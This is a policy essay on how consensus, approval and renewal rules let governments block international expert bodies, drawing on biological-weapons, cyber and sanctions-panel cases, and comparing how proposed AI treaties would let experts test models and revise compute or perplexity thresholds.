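An expiry date can remove a rule that nobody needs, but it can also end the expert body that reviews the rules. States control an expert body when they create it, when they approve its findings and when they renew its mandate. Many international bodies decide by consensus, meaning without a vote and only if no state objects. Where consensus is required, a single government can stop the work at any of these points.

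### Creating the body: biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but it has no permanent body to assess new science. UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded its parties of this on 7 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The Chemical Weapons Convention avoided this problem because its text required a scientific advisory board from the start. The parties to the biological treaty are negotiating theirs about half a century after their treaty took effect.

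In 2022, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) decided to develop a mechanism for reviewing science and technology, and asked a working group open to every party to recommend a design. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed a hybrid with two standing bodies. Every state could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and write a broad survey. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 of those experts would meet for six days and produce findings and recommendations. Temporary groups of up to 15 people could study narrow questions.

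The division is sensible because the large group gives every country a voice and the small one can do detailed work. The draft also staggers terms by drawing lots to decide which of the first members serve two years and which serve three. But it gives governments many opportunities to interfere. A scientist needs a government's nomination and the review conference's approval to join the committee. Any state could stop a temporary group from starting work by objecting in writing, whereas a single objection can't stop an amendment to the shipping rules.

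The working group's meeting on 18 August 2026 showed how many details can hold up such a body. Most speakers wanted the text to call for fair geographical representation and gender balance among the experts. The United States wanted neither, so the wording stayed open, according to the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. Delegates then argued about conflicts of interest. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, asked whether they would blame the expert or the nominating government if an expert lied in a declaration. The UK suggested reviewing the expert's membership, while India preferred voluntary declarations. Russia opposed the paragraph and warned that states could use groundless accusations to block the experts' work. That could happen, but a quick way of settling accusations would be a better response than having no declarations.

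The dispute over reporting mattered more. Russia and Cuba wanted the committee's annual reports to go to the review conference, which meets every five years. Russia pointed out that the convention assigns the review of new science to that conference. The UK replied that holding the annual reports for five years would seriously undermine the advice. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a smaller group agreed the next day that the Review Group will report to states every year and the review conference will receive a five-year compilation.

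That result was good for speed, but it may have made the committee somewhat less independent. Under the agreed wording, reports go "through the Review Group", where every government can have its own nominee. Iran had argued for this order. A government that disliked the committee's findings could try to soften them in the Review Group before other states saw them.

Delegates also disagreed about whether the experts should need consensus to adopt their reports. Some wanted this, although many of them would accept a report that set out rival views, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The 2025 draft asks for reports "adopted by consensus, including different and any minority views". Under this wording, members might only have to agree that the report describes their disagreement fairly, or one member might be able to withhold consent until the others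 weaken their finding. Delegates discussed what consensus meant in this context in August 2025 but reached no firm conclusion, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). A year later, Meyer set the role of consensus aside so that talks on other subjects could continue.

States are also negotiating the science mechanism as part of a larger package. Some want a matching mechanism for international assistance, which raises an old argument about whether exporters may refuse to sell biological equipment. In August, Russia withheld agreement on several paragraphs about the science mechanism until others accepted a paragraph from a different part of the report. A trade dispute could therefore block a scientific body even if almost every delegation wants one.

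By the end of August 2026, delegations had agreed on 93.5% of the text at least informally, but no paragraph is final until the states accept the whole report. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". The last session opened on 7 December and was due to end on 11 December. The parties' annual meeting was to follow on 14–16 December, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*. Even with an agreement, the mechanism would need approval from the 2027 review conference, and the next review conference after that is due in 2032.

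CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the countries that have blocked consensus in recent years. In December 2024, for example, Russia blocked a plan to use a special conference to create the mechanisms sooner. Other countries have also used this power. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft protocol on verification, ending more than six years of negotiations.

Turnover among the diplomats made the talks harder. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations had taught delegates how scientific advice works. By February 2026, perhaps only a handful of the government representatives at the talks had received that training, according to CBW Events. Officials who receive expert advice change jobs too, so they can lose track of the reasons for past decisions, just as treaty designers fear experts will. An AI treaty's secretariat would need to brief new diplomats as regularly as new experts.

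States can also let experts talk for years and then refuse to open treaty negotiations. A UN group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, since 2017. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

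A majority vote avoids this kind of deadlock, as it did when the General Assembly appointed the UN AI Panel over US objections. However, a state that loses the vote may still reject the body. For an AI treaty, the best time to agree on expert review is probably during the original negotiations, when states still want concessions from one another. Once the treaty is in force, a government that dislikes expert review can refuse it without giving anything up.

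### Approving the findings: the UN's cyber groups

Between 2004 and 2021, six UN groups of governmental experts studied how states should behave in cyberspace. Each government with a seat appointed its own expert, and each group could issue a report only by consensus. Any of these governments could therefore use its expert to block or weaken the findings.

| Group | Members | Report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
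| 2004–2005 | 15 | No | Split over military uses and whether to discuss online content |
| 2009–2010 | 15 | Yes | Recommended more dialogue, cooperation and exchange of information |
| 2012–2013 | 15 | Yes | Agreed that international law applies in cyberspace |
| 2014–2015 | 20 | Yes | Agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states |
| 2016–2017 | 25 | No | Split over self-defence, countermeasures and the laws of war |
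| 2019–2021 | 25 | Yes | Explained the norms in more detail |

According to Digital Watch's *UN Group of Governmental Experts*, the first group could not agree on how digital technology affected military affairs or whether its subject included the information that networks carry. IDSA's *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run* says the permanent members of the Security Council were divided and few countries yet took much interest in the subject.

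The fifth group failed because its members disagreed about how international law applied to cyber operations. The Cipher Brief lists disputes over the right to self-defence and over countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take in response to another state's violation. Members also disagreed about whether the laws of war apply to cyber conflicts, according to ECFR's *The UN GGE is dead*. Better technical knowledge would not have settled these political and legal questions.

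EUISS's *Minilateralism and norms in cyberspace* attributes the 2017 deadlock partly to the group's growing membership. Larger groups do contain more potential objectors, but the record gives this explanation little support, because the first group failed with 15 members and the sixth succeeded with 25.

Changes in membership don't explain the failures well either. The five permanent members of the Security Council sat in every group, while most other seats moved between countries. The share of countries that had not sat in the previous group was almost the same in the fourth group (10 of 20), which agreed on a report, as in the fifth (12 of 25), which did not. Cuba, which had no seat in the previous two groups, publicly rejected the fifth group's language on self-defence. But Russia and China, which had helped to write every earlier report, reportedly had objections too.

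The fifth group was only partly reopening settled points. The 2013 report had confirmed that international law applied in cyberspace but left much of the detail open, and experts in 2017 were arguing about what that agreement meant in practice. Some governments had probably accepted the general statement because it was vague. An AI body could end up in the same dispute if it agreed that "dangerous autonomy" needs limits and left its successors to define the term.

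Progress was still slow. *Incremental Progress or Circular Motion?*, ICT4Peace's review of the sixth group's report, described progress that can appear "more of a circular than linear nature". The sixth group spent much of its time explaining norms that an earlier group had agreed six years before. It did record that the laws of war apply in armed conflict, a point that had divided the fifth group. This may have been easier because Cuba no longer had a seat, but a report has less authority if it depends on leaving out an objector.

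Rotation seems to have been better at spreading understanding. More than thirty countries held a seat at some point, so more governments had officials who knew the subject and had helped write the text. According to IDSA, later working groups, open to every UN member, built on the expert reports. The second working group created a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. This evidence is suggestive at best, because cyberattacks were also becoming more common and would have drawn governments into the subject anyway.

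The approval rule did more obvious damage. *Turning down the heat on cyber norms*, from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, explains that a group could produce either a consensus report or no report. The fifth group may have agreed on a good deal, but the public never learned what. If the experts had been able to publish the agreed sections and list their disagreements, the next group could have built on that work. Governments did not convene that group until 2019.

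### Renewing the mandate: North Korea

The Security Council created a panel of experts in 2009 to investigate violations of its sanctions on North Korea. From 2013 the panel had eight experts, including nationals of all five permanent members of the Council. They investigated illegal oil deliveries, arms sales and thefts by hackers, and named ships, companies and people in their reports. This was compliance review, so their work was more accusatory than rule review would be.

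The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year, which required nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. On 28 March 2024, 13 members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal. The panel ended when its mandate expired on 30 April.

Russia argued that the sanctions were outdated and wanted the Council to set an end date for them. The case for an end date is reasonable, since sanctions without one can outlast their purpose. But Russia's veto also ended the panel's investigation into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. In late April, after the veto but before the mandate ended, experts from the panel told a Council committee that missile debris found in the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv came from a North Korean ballistic missile.

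The sanctions remained in force, but there was no longer a UN panel to report who was breaking them. In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and its second, that October, covered cybercrime and North Korean IT workers abroad.

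Russia can't veto the new team or delay its reports, but the team has no UN mandate, and its members are all US allies or close partners. The old panel's findings were harder to dismiss because its members included Russian and Chinese experts. If an AI treaty lost its expert body, like-minded states could set up a similar substitute. It might work faster, but it would have much less chance of persuading a government outside the coalition to accept a new threshold.

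Annual renewal can influence experts even when no state uses its veto, because a panel has a reason to be careful about any state whose consent it will need at the next renewal vote. Rotating the members does not protect against this, since new members depend on the same vote.

### Sovereignty and the freedom to publish

Governments have serious reasons to insist on consensus. A state accepts a treaty voluntarily, and it may not want foreign experts to expand its obligations. Findings can harm a state even before they bind anyone, since rivals may cite them to justify sanctions or export controls. Countries with few specialists may be unable to check a report written mostly by people from richer states. A consensus rule gives these countries some power to demand an explanation, and it helps keep reluctant states in the treaty. During the talks on biological weapons, several delegations said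 that multilateralism rests on consensus.

Scientists who want to publish without government approval reply that whether a model can help someone make a virus is a question of fact. A government's right to reject a proposed rule doesn't entitle it to suppress the evidence for that rule. If diplomats edit a finding, readers can't tell which parts are science and which are concessions. A warning can also lose its value while governments argue about wording. Meyer accepted part of this argument in February 2026, when he recognised that scientific determinations differ from political ones.

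The disagreement largely depends on what happens after the experts report. If their finding automatically lowers a computing threshold, it works like a law, and states can fairly demand a say. If governments still have to vote on the threshold, publishing the report takes no legal power from them. They can ignore it, although doing so is embarrassing. In that case, sovereignty is a strong reason for states to control the decision but only a weak reason for them to control the report's text.

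Experts can't always separate facts from value judgements. They make value judgements when they call a risk "unacceptable" or choose which threats to study first. Their reports could say how likely an AI model is to help an attacker and leave states to decide how much risk is acceptable. This would remove some of the reasons for requiring political approval of the reports, though a state would probably still object if a report reflected badly on its companies.

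### Minority statements

A rule allowing minority statements lets an expert group publish a report even when its members disagree. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that speakers at an August 2026 event said recording dissent can be more useful than forcing agreement. Such a rule could have kept the 2017 cyber group's two years of work from being lost.

The drawback is that a government could easily tell its expert to object to every inconvenient finding, and a reader might mistake one objection among 25 experts for an even split. The report should therefore give the number on each side, name the dissenters and require them to state their reasons and evidence. But naming them exposes honest experts to pressure from home. A body could publish the names only after the experts' terms ended, but readers would then have to wait to learn whose interests might lie behind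 an objection.

Minority statements also need a deadline. If every member must approve the report that contains them, a single member can still delay it. A simple remedy is to publish the report on a fixed date, with any objections submitted by then.

### Publication by default

Under the 2025 draft for the biological weapons mechanism, findings "may be posted online". Changing "may" to "will" would remove a possible way for states to block publication. An AI treaty could give governments 30 days to comment on a report and then require its publication with their comments, whether or not they liked it.

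This would not prevent pressure during drafting. In 2018 the US ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, accused Russia of pressing the North Korea panel to change a report on sanctions violations. A treaty could require the secretariat to keep the experts' first complete draft and publish every later change a government requested. Diplomats might then make their requests by telephone, but they would find it harder to rewrite whole sections that way.

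Before publishing a report, the experts would need to remove details that could help an attacker, and companies would also ask them to remove trade secrets. The treaty should list the permitted grounds for redaction and let a small committee that excludes the affected country apply them. The public version should still state the conclusion, because otherwise security could become an excuse for hiding any embarrassing result.

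### Votes in place of consensus

Consensus becomes harder to reach as a group grows. If each member independently has a chance *p* of blocking a report, the chance that a group of *n* members agrees is:

chance of consensus = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.5%, a committee of 25 would agree about 88% of the time, but a group of 190 states would agree about 39% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real states often object in blocs and negotiators can remove some objections. They suggest that in the biological weapons design, a report is more likely to get stuck in the open Review Group than in the smaller committee.

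A two-thirds vote would let 17 of 25 experts adopt a report over eight objections. But a majority can be wrong about a fact, and a government whose experts keep losing votes may stop sending good ones. Votes seem best suited to practical decisions, such as starting a temporary group or closing a draft. When experts disagree about a finding, readers learn more from each side's reasons than from the result of a vote.

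Governments could still insist on consensus when deciding what to do with the report. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, for instance, took years to replace a computer measure that people knew was failing. With better rules for the experts, the public would at least be able to see that governments had been warned and failed to act.

### Mandates that continue unless ended

Even with the same Council members, votes and veto powers, the North Korea panel would probably have survived if its mandate had continued by default until the Council voted to end it. Russia would then have needed nine votes to end the panel, and the United States, the United Kingdom or France could have vetoed the proposal.

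The Council has used a default of this kind before. Under its 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, earlier sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. They returned in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A default can therefore prevent a veto from blocking an outcome without ensuring that the states that opposed the outcome cooperate.

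The 2025 draft from the biological weapons negotiations would keep the treaty's small support staff in place unless states decided otherwise, but the science mechanism would need renewal at the next review conference. In February 2026, delegates still disagreed over whether the mechanism should need renewal or continue until a conference ended it. Under a consensus rule, this choice could determine whether the mechanism lasts five years or indefinitely.

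A permanent mandate makes it harder to close a body that has stopped being useful, and may make states less willing to create the body in the first place. For an AI treaty, a reasonable compromise would be a mandate that continues unless two thirds of the parties vote to end it, with an outside review every five years. Temporary groups could keep their end dates, because the permanent body could create new groups.

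States that can't end an expert body can still deprive it of money or members. The planned measures to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention would cost two to three times the treaty's current budget, according to CBW Events. A government could withhold its contribution, refuse to nominate experts or delay replacements until too few members remain to hold a meeting. The 2025 draft guards against delayed replacements by keeping the chair and vice-chairs in office until states appoint successors. An AI treaty could do the same for every member. It could also fund the experts from compulsory contributions, with a reserve large enough for at least a year's work.

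## What proposed AI agreements would let experts see and change

Even with a secure mandate and a budget, experts need access to AI models and the authority to change the rules. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted several agreements that would restrict the most capable models, mostly by capping the computing power developers may use to train them. The drafts give experts very different powers, and none includes a plan for rotating the experts.

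### Two drafts on superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fear that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, would lead to human extinction. The limit is strict, since they estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations.

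The experts would work for a new Coalition Technical Body. Before any training run above 10²² operations, the developer's government would have to give this body the training code and supervised access to the data. The body could request copies of the model during training and pause the run if it saw worrying abilities or behaviour. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would also have to approve each run in writing. The chemical weapons organisation's AI group had no comparable rights.

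The technical body could change the training limits, the number of chips a cluster may contain before it needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted AI research. In urgent cases, its Director-General could make such a change immediately for 30 days. To last longer, the change would need approval from an Executive Council, whose first members, the United States and China, could each veto it.

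Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement against short-term pressure to relax its limits. But it also makes the limits hard to tighten. They cite evidence that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, so a government that wanted weaker rules could get them by vetoing every reduction in the limits.

To keep their limits from becoming outdated, the proposed agreements rely mainly on restricting research that makes training more efficient. If that worked, the limits would need fewer revisions. The ban would also remove much of the reason for rotating experts. After several years, few people outside the technical body would have recent experience of training powerful models, so new members would bring little knowledge that the old ones lacked.

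A second draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft has the same training limits and much of the same wording, but it distributes power differently. Its expert staff would belong to the technical secretariat of a new International Superintelligence Agency, and an Executive Council of 15 states would oversee them. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and ten other states would be elected to two-year terms, five each year.

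No state on this council has a veto, so a majority could outvote both the United States and China. The Director-General could again make urgent changes for 30 days, after which the council would have 24 hours to seek consensus before voting. A majority of the members present and voting would decide. That means eight votes if all 15 take part, but ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough if only ten attend.

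Changing the main text would be much harder. Under *Article XIV* of the website's draft, a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and every party must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, silence counts as consent, as it does in shipping, but the amendment still fails if even one party rejects it within 90 days. In Scher and colleagues' version, only the Executive Council can amend the agreement, by consensus. Other parties can make recommendations but have no vote, however many of them join.

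Both drafts call for a conference every three years to review the whole agreement. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the computing power needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 27 between conferences. They accept that the interval may need to be shorter.

### Who sees the test results

Both drafts tie revision to testing. Under Article XIII of the website's version, the agency's staff may test any model whose training a state has declared, and the results help them decide whether the thresholds need to change. These tests would provide good evidence because the staff would run them instead of relying on a company's report.

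The drafts differ over who else learns the results. The agency proposed on the website would tell governments about a declared training run only if it found a violation. It could give officials a summary of its tests, and could release details if the Director-General thought this might be necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. Council members might therefore have to vote on lowering the threshold without seeing most of the evidence for doing so.

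Scher and colleagues' technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The two governments could then check the experts' reasoning, which should make a veto based on distrust alone less likely. But companies in each country would have to accept that their training code might reach the other country's officials. Other countries subject to the rules would see much less.

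Neither arrangement suits a rotating task force very well. If its members came from many countries, the website's secrecy rules would stop them from explaining their findings at home. Under the other draft, an expert from Brazil or India might help write a finding based on evidence that only the US and Chinese governments could read in full.

### National institutes and a yearly meeting

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less drastic "conditional" treaty. Developers could train models above a computing threshold, but only under strict oversight. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test AI models, would set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it. They would also test models during development, with access to at least some of the models' internal workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, governments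 would have to make sure development paused.

This design gives experts more direct power than most. It also relies on existing organisations, which could save the months an international body would spend recruiting. Its weak point is how it handles disagreement between institutes. Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, and would therefore need to accept one another's results. Yet the proposal includes no voting rule for cases where, for example, the American institute wants a higher threshold than the British one. As of early 2025, China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

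Staff exchanges could be a modest form of rotation. If each institute lent two testers to another for a year, the testers would learn how the host institute reached its results. Mutual recognition would then depend less on trust between governments.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) leaves the first revisions to diplomats. States would ban models above 10²⁴ operations and regulate those above 10²¹. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper threshold. *Taking control* (2023), which Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil, also calls for yearly meetings on the threshold.

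The article on threshold revisions usefully sets a yearly meeting, but it doesn't assign experts to prepare it or specify the majority needed to change a threshold. Experts would get real power only later, through an international agency that states would promise to negotiate over in good faith. The agency would adjust both thresholds and could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. If the negotiations failed, nobody would be responsible for telling states at the yearly meeting what had changed. Heim and Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, think thresholds may need revision every couple of months.

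The same numerical limit can allow different amounts of computation, depending on how operations are counted. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, a fairly precise kind of calculation. Scher and colleagues convert everything to 16-bit operations, or use the raw total if it is higher. A run of 10²⁴ 32-bit operations would be exactly at Miotti's limit but would probably count as about twice the limit in the other draft. A technical task force should settle details like this, since a developer could otherwise fit more computation under a limit by changing the format of its calculations.

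| Draft | What experts may examine | What experts may change | Who can overrule them | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Code, data and models from runs above 10²² operations | Training limits, chip-cluster size and research boundaries | The United States or China | None for experts; the Director-General serves at most eight years |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Much the same | Much the same | A majority of the council | Ten of the council's 15 state seats; none for experts |
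| Scholefield and colleagues | Models above the threshold, including internal workings | The threshold and how to calculate it | Unclear | None |
| Miotti | Left to later negotiation | Nothing at first; both thresholds once an agency exists | Unclear | None |

### Experts who decide when to loosen the limits

Most of these drafts focus on tightening the rules. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how states would decide that they could safely relax them. Finke looked at eight treaties or groups of treaties, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, and found that none sets specific conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose.

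One option is to appoint a council of AI safety experts and loosen the limits when they approve. The council might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the limits. Finke sees two reasons why a state might reject the council's judgement. The state and the council may weigh risks differently, for instance if a government worries more about mass unemployment and the experts worry more about AI escaping human control. The states as a group may also be more or less cautious than the council. Governments would see a binding judgement as a limit on their sovereignty and might refuse to join.

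The objection holds even if the experts are right about every fact. Suppose they conclude that lifting the limits would raise the chance of extinction from 2% to 3% and add one percentage point a year to economic growth. Two governments could agree on both figures and still make opposite choices, because they disagree about how much risk to accept for a richer economy.

Finke therefore considers giving the council narrower questions. It could judge whether researchers can prove that a system meets a safety requirement, or whether determined attackers can still make a model produce harmful output. States would choose the questions in advance, and the experts would say whether anyone had answered them.

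Narrow questions are easier to check, but their answers can mislead. Finke describes a safety test in which attackers spent 3,000 hours trying to break a model's safeguards. They often succeeded on individual tasks, but none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have loosened its limits too early. This is a fairly strong argument for bringing in new testers before a decision, even if the permanent experts feel sure of the answer.

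Finke's recommendation leaves the final decision to governments. A new organisation, set up when the agreement begins, would propose conditions for loosening the limits. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties did not agree to the conditions within five years, they would have to extend the agreement by two years or end it.

The time for study is sensible, because the experts could watch how safety research developed under the limits before setting a standard for it. But, as with other expiry dates, governments that want no limits could refuse to agree and let the limits expire. Finke suggests that approval from a chosen subset of states might be enough to continue, and a treaty would probably need such a rule.

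### Choosing what to measure

Inspectors can check computing power fairly easily, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

A language model first learns by predicting the next fragment of a text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model remains about that fragment, so a lower figure is better. Researchers often give its logarithm, the loss:

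perplexity = e^loss

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and models began solving open problems in mathematics once it reached about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of about 2.7, meaning it was about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely fragments. The later models had a perplexity of about 2.1. The gap looks small for such a large difference in ability, so a treaty limit would have to specify the figure and the test behind it very precisely.

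A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over a computing threshold because it still applies when a developer finds a more efficient training method and the model's loss falls. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee, under the name Tenobrus, who made this argument but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure. Experts wouldn't have to lower a perplexity limit every year just to keep covering the same pretrained models.

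Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea of limits a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. These limits would rise as safeguards improved, moving in the opposite direction from a computing threshold. The Rupture Brief notes that the essay names neither an outside verifier nor a government overseer, which leaves the hardest decision, whether the safeguards are good enough, to the companies that want to proceed.

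Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024, had almost the same loss, about 0.904, so a perplexity limit would have treated them the same. Yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on the capability index Kaplan used, according to The Rupture Brief.

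A treaty that capped pretraining alone could even make things worse, because companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". He also thinks developers could game the measure, for example by stopping pretraining just short of the limit and making up the difference later. Each company currently tests its models on its own private code, so nobody can compare their scores, and a company that wanted more room under the limit could choose code that is harder to predict.

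An expert body could fix the comparison by testing every model on the same secret collection of text. It would have to measure loss per character, because different models divide text into fragments of different lengths. The experts would also need new text for each round, in case a company had obtained the old collection and trained on it. These steps would not solve the problem with reinforcement learning.

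The two superintelligence drafts handle this point better than their crude measure suggests. Both count reinforcement learning as training and set a separate limit of 10²³ operations on training after the first stage. A sensible treaty might use several measures and apply its safeguards to any model that exceeded one of them. It would cover some harmless models, but developers could no longer avoid the safeguards by improving the one thing the experts had not counted.

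### Access inside the companies

The draft agreements would give experts a legal right to examine models. Companies have recently begun to give some outsiders access voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations. These evaluators would have access to data and systems comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and would verify safety practices and report incidents.

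In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

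These arrangements are better than any that the UN panel or the chemical weapons organisation has had. An evaluator inside a company can see a problem before release and ask staff about it. METR works with both companies, so it may also notice when they use the same word for two different tests. That would be very useful to a treaty body comparing models.

Access by invitation is still a weak foundation for a treaty, because the company can stop inviting evaluators. An agreed scope can leave out the system that matters most, and the company usually knows which one that is. Delays also matter more when experts are trying to change a rule. If a company obtained a six-week delay, a 30-day emergency order could expire before other experts read the report behind it. A treaty should let evaluators send the unredacted report to the task force immediately, even if the public version is delayed or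 redacted.

The information that Anthropic wants evaluators to monitor would also help address Kaplan's objection. It includes how the company divides its computing power and how much of its AI research is done by AI. If developers moved resources from pretraining to reinforcement learning to get around a limit, evaluators could see the change in records of computing use before they saw it in a finished model.

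### Rotation and secrets

Every new expert with this kind of access learns things that companies and governments want to keep secret. The number who have ever had access grows steadily:

people who have had access = seats + new members per year × years

With 27 seats and nine new members a year, 117 people would have had access after ten years, compared with 27 if the members never changed. If each person had a 0.5% chance of ever leaking something serious, the chance of at least one leak would be about 44% for the rotating body and 13% for a permanent one. The 0.5% is a guess, but rotation would raise the risk at any similar figure.

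Much of what the experts learn would lose its value quickly. A former member who remembers the weaknesses of a three-year-old model can do little harm if nobody uses the model any more. The companies also share these secrets with many of their own staff. Scher and colleagues counted 470 contributors in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5, so nine more people a year would be a small addition.

Governments will probably care more about who learns a secret than how many people do. An American official may accept 470 OpenAI employees knowing how a model works and still object to one Chinese expert knowing it. Rotation makes this worse, because each new member needs a security check and may later join a rival company. Some secrets also stay dangerous after a newer model comes out, such as instructions for making a virus or knowledge of how inspectors catch cheating.

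The best way to protect company secrets is to give most task force members less access. Three or four testers could examine a model at the company's premises, while the other members saw the results and questioned the testers about them. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to take data or storage devices away from a training site. A treaty could also bar members from working for another AI developer for a year after they leave, and pay them for that year, since few good researchers would accept a year without income.

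Large committees would be much harder to protect. In the website's draft, every party sends a representative to the division that decides which AI research to restrict. If 190 states joined and changed their representatives every three years, about 63 new people would arrive each year. Some of them would need to read research that the treaty forbids anyone to publish.

### Revising a threshold, step by step

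Suppose one of the two superintelligence drafts is in force, with its limit at 10²⁴ operations. A developer declares a training run of 4 × 10²³ operations, well within the limit. Tests then show that the model is as capable as models trained with 10²⁴ operations were when the agreement began, so the limit has become 2.5 times too loose.

Neither draft provides for a task force, but both let the Director-General create technical divisions, so a temporary one seems possible. For example, the Director-General might appoint nine experts from a roster. Three would have worked on the previous review and know the reasons for the current limit. The other six would have joined since then, including two who had recently tested models inside companies.

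The day after the test results, the Director-General issues an emergency order lowering the limit to 4 × 10²³ for 30 days. The task force spends most of that time checking whether the results are real. A second team repeats the tests, in case the developer trained the model on similar questions. The experts also test other declared models to see whether the new training method has spread.

They then have to choose a number that will still work at the next review. If computing needs keep falling to a third each year, the calculation is:

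new limit = computing power needed now ÷ 3^(years until the next review)

| Next review | New limit in operations |
|---|---|
| In six months | 2.3 × 10²³ |
| In one year | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| In three years | 1.5 × 10²² |

If the next review were three years away, the experts would have to ban almost everything above 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring starts. Frequent reviews therefore benefit developers as well as the public, because the experts need a smaller safety margin. The task force recommends 2.3 × 10²³ and another review in six months. One member dissents, arguing that the new method was a single jump and that 4 × 10²³ would be low enough. The dissenter could be right, since Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut computing needs by a factor of about seven.

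The drafts now lead to different decisions:

| Day | Scher and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency limit of 4 × 10²³ takes effect | The same |
| 21 | The task force reports, and the United States and China receive all the evidence | The task force reports, and the 15 council members may receive only a summary |
| 29 | The two governments negotiate | The council has 24 hours to seek consensus |
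| 30 | Both governments must approve | A majority of those voting must approve |
| 31, if approval fails | The limit returns to 10²⁴ | The limit returns to 10²⁴ |

Suppose the United States objects because several of its companies plan runs of about 5 × 10²³ operations. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, its veto restores the old limit, but Chinese inspectors must still approve each run, and they can refuse. The two governments would then fight over individual runs, which gives both a reason to compromise on the limit. The approval requirement also lets either government hold up a harmless project for political reasons.

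Under the website's draft, the United States could lose the vote ten to five and still have to obey the new limit. It could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. A government that foresaw this might never join. The majority rule makes revision faster in theory, but it probably also makes the United States, whose companies matter most, less likely to join.

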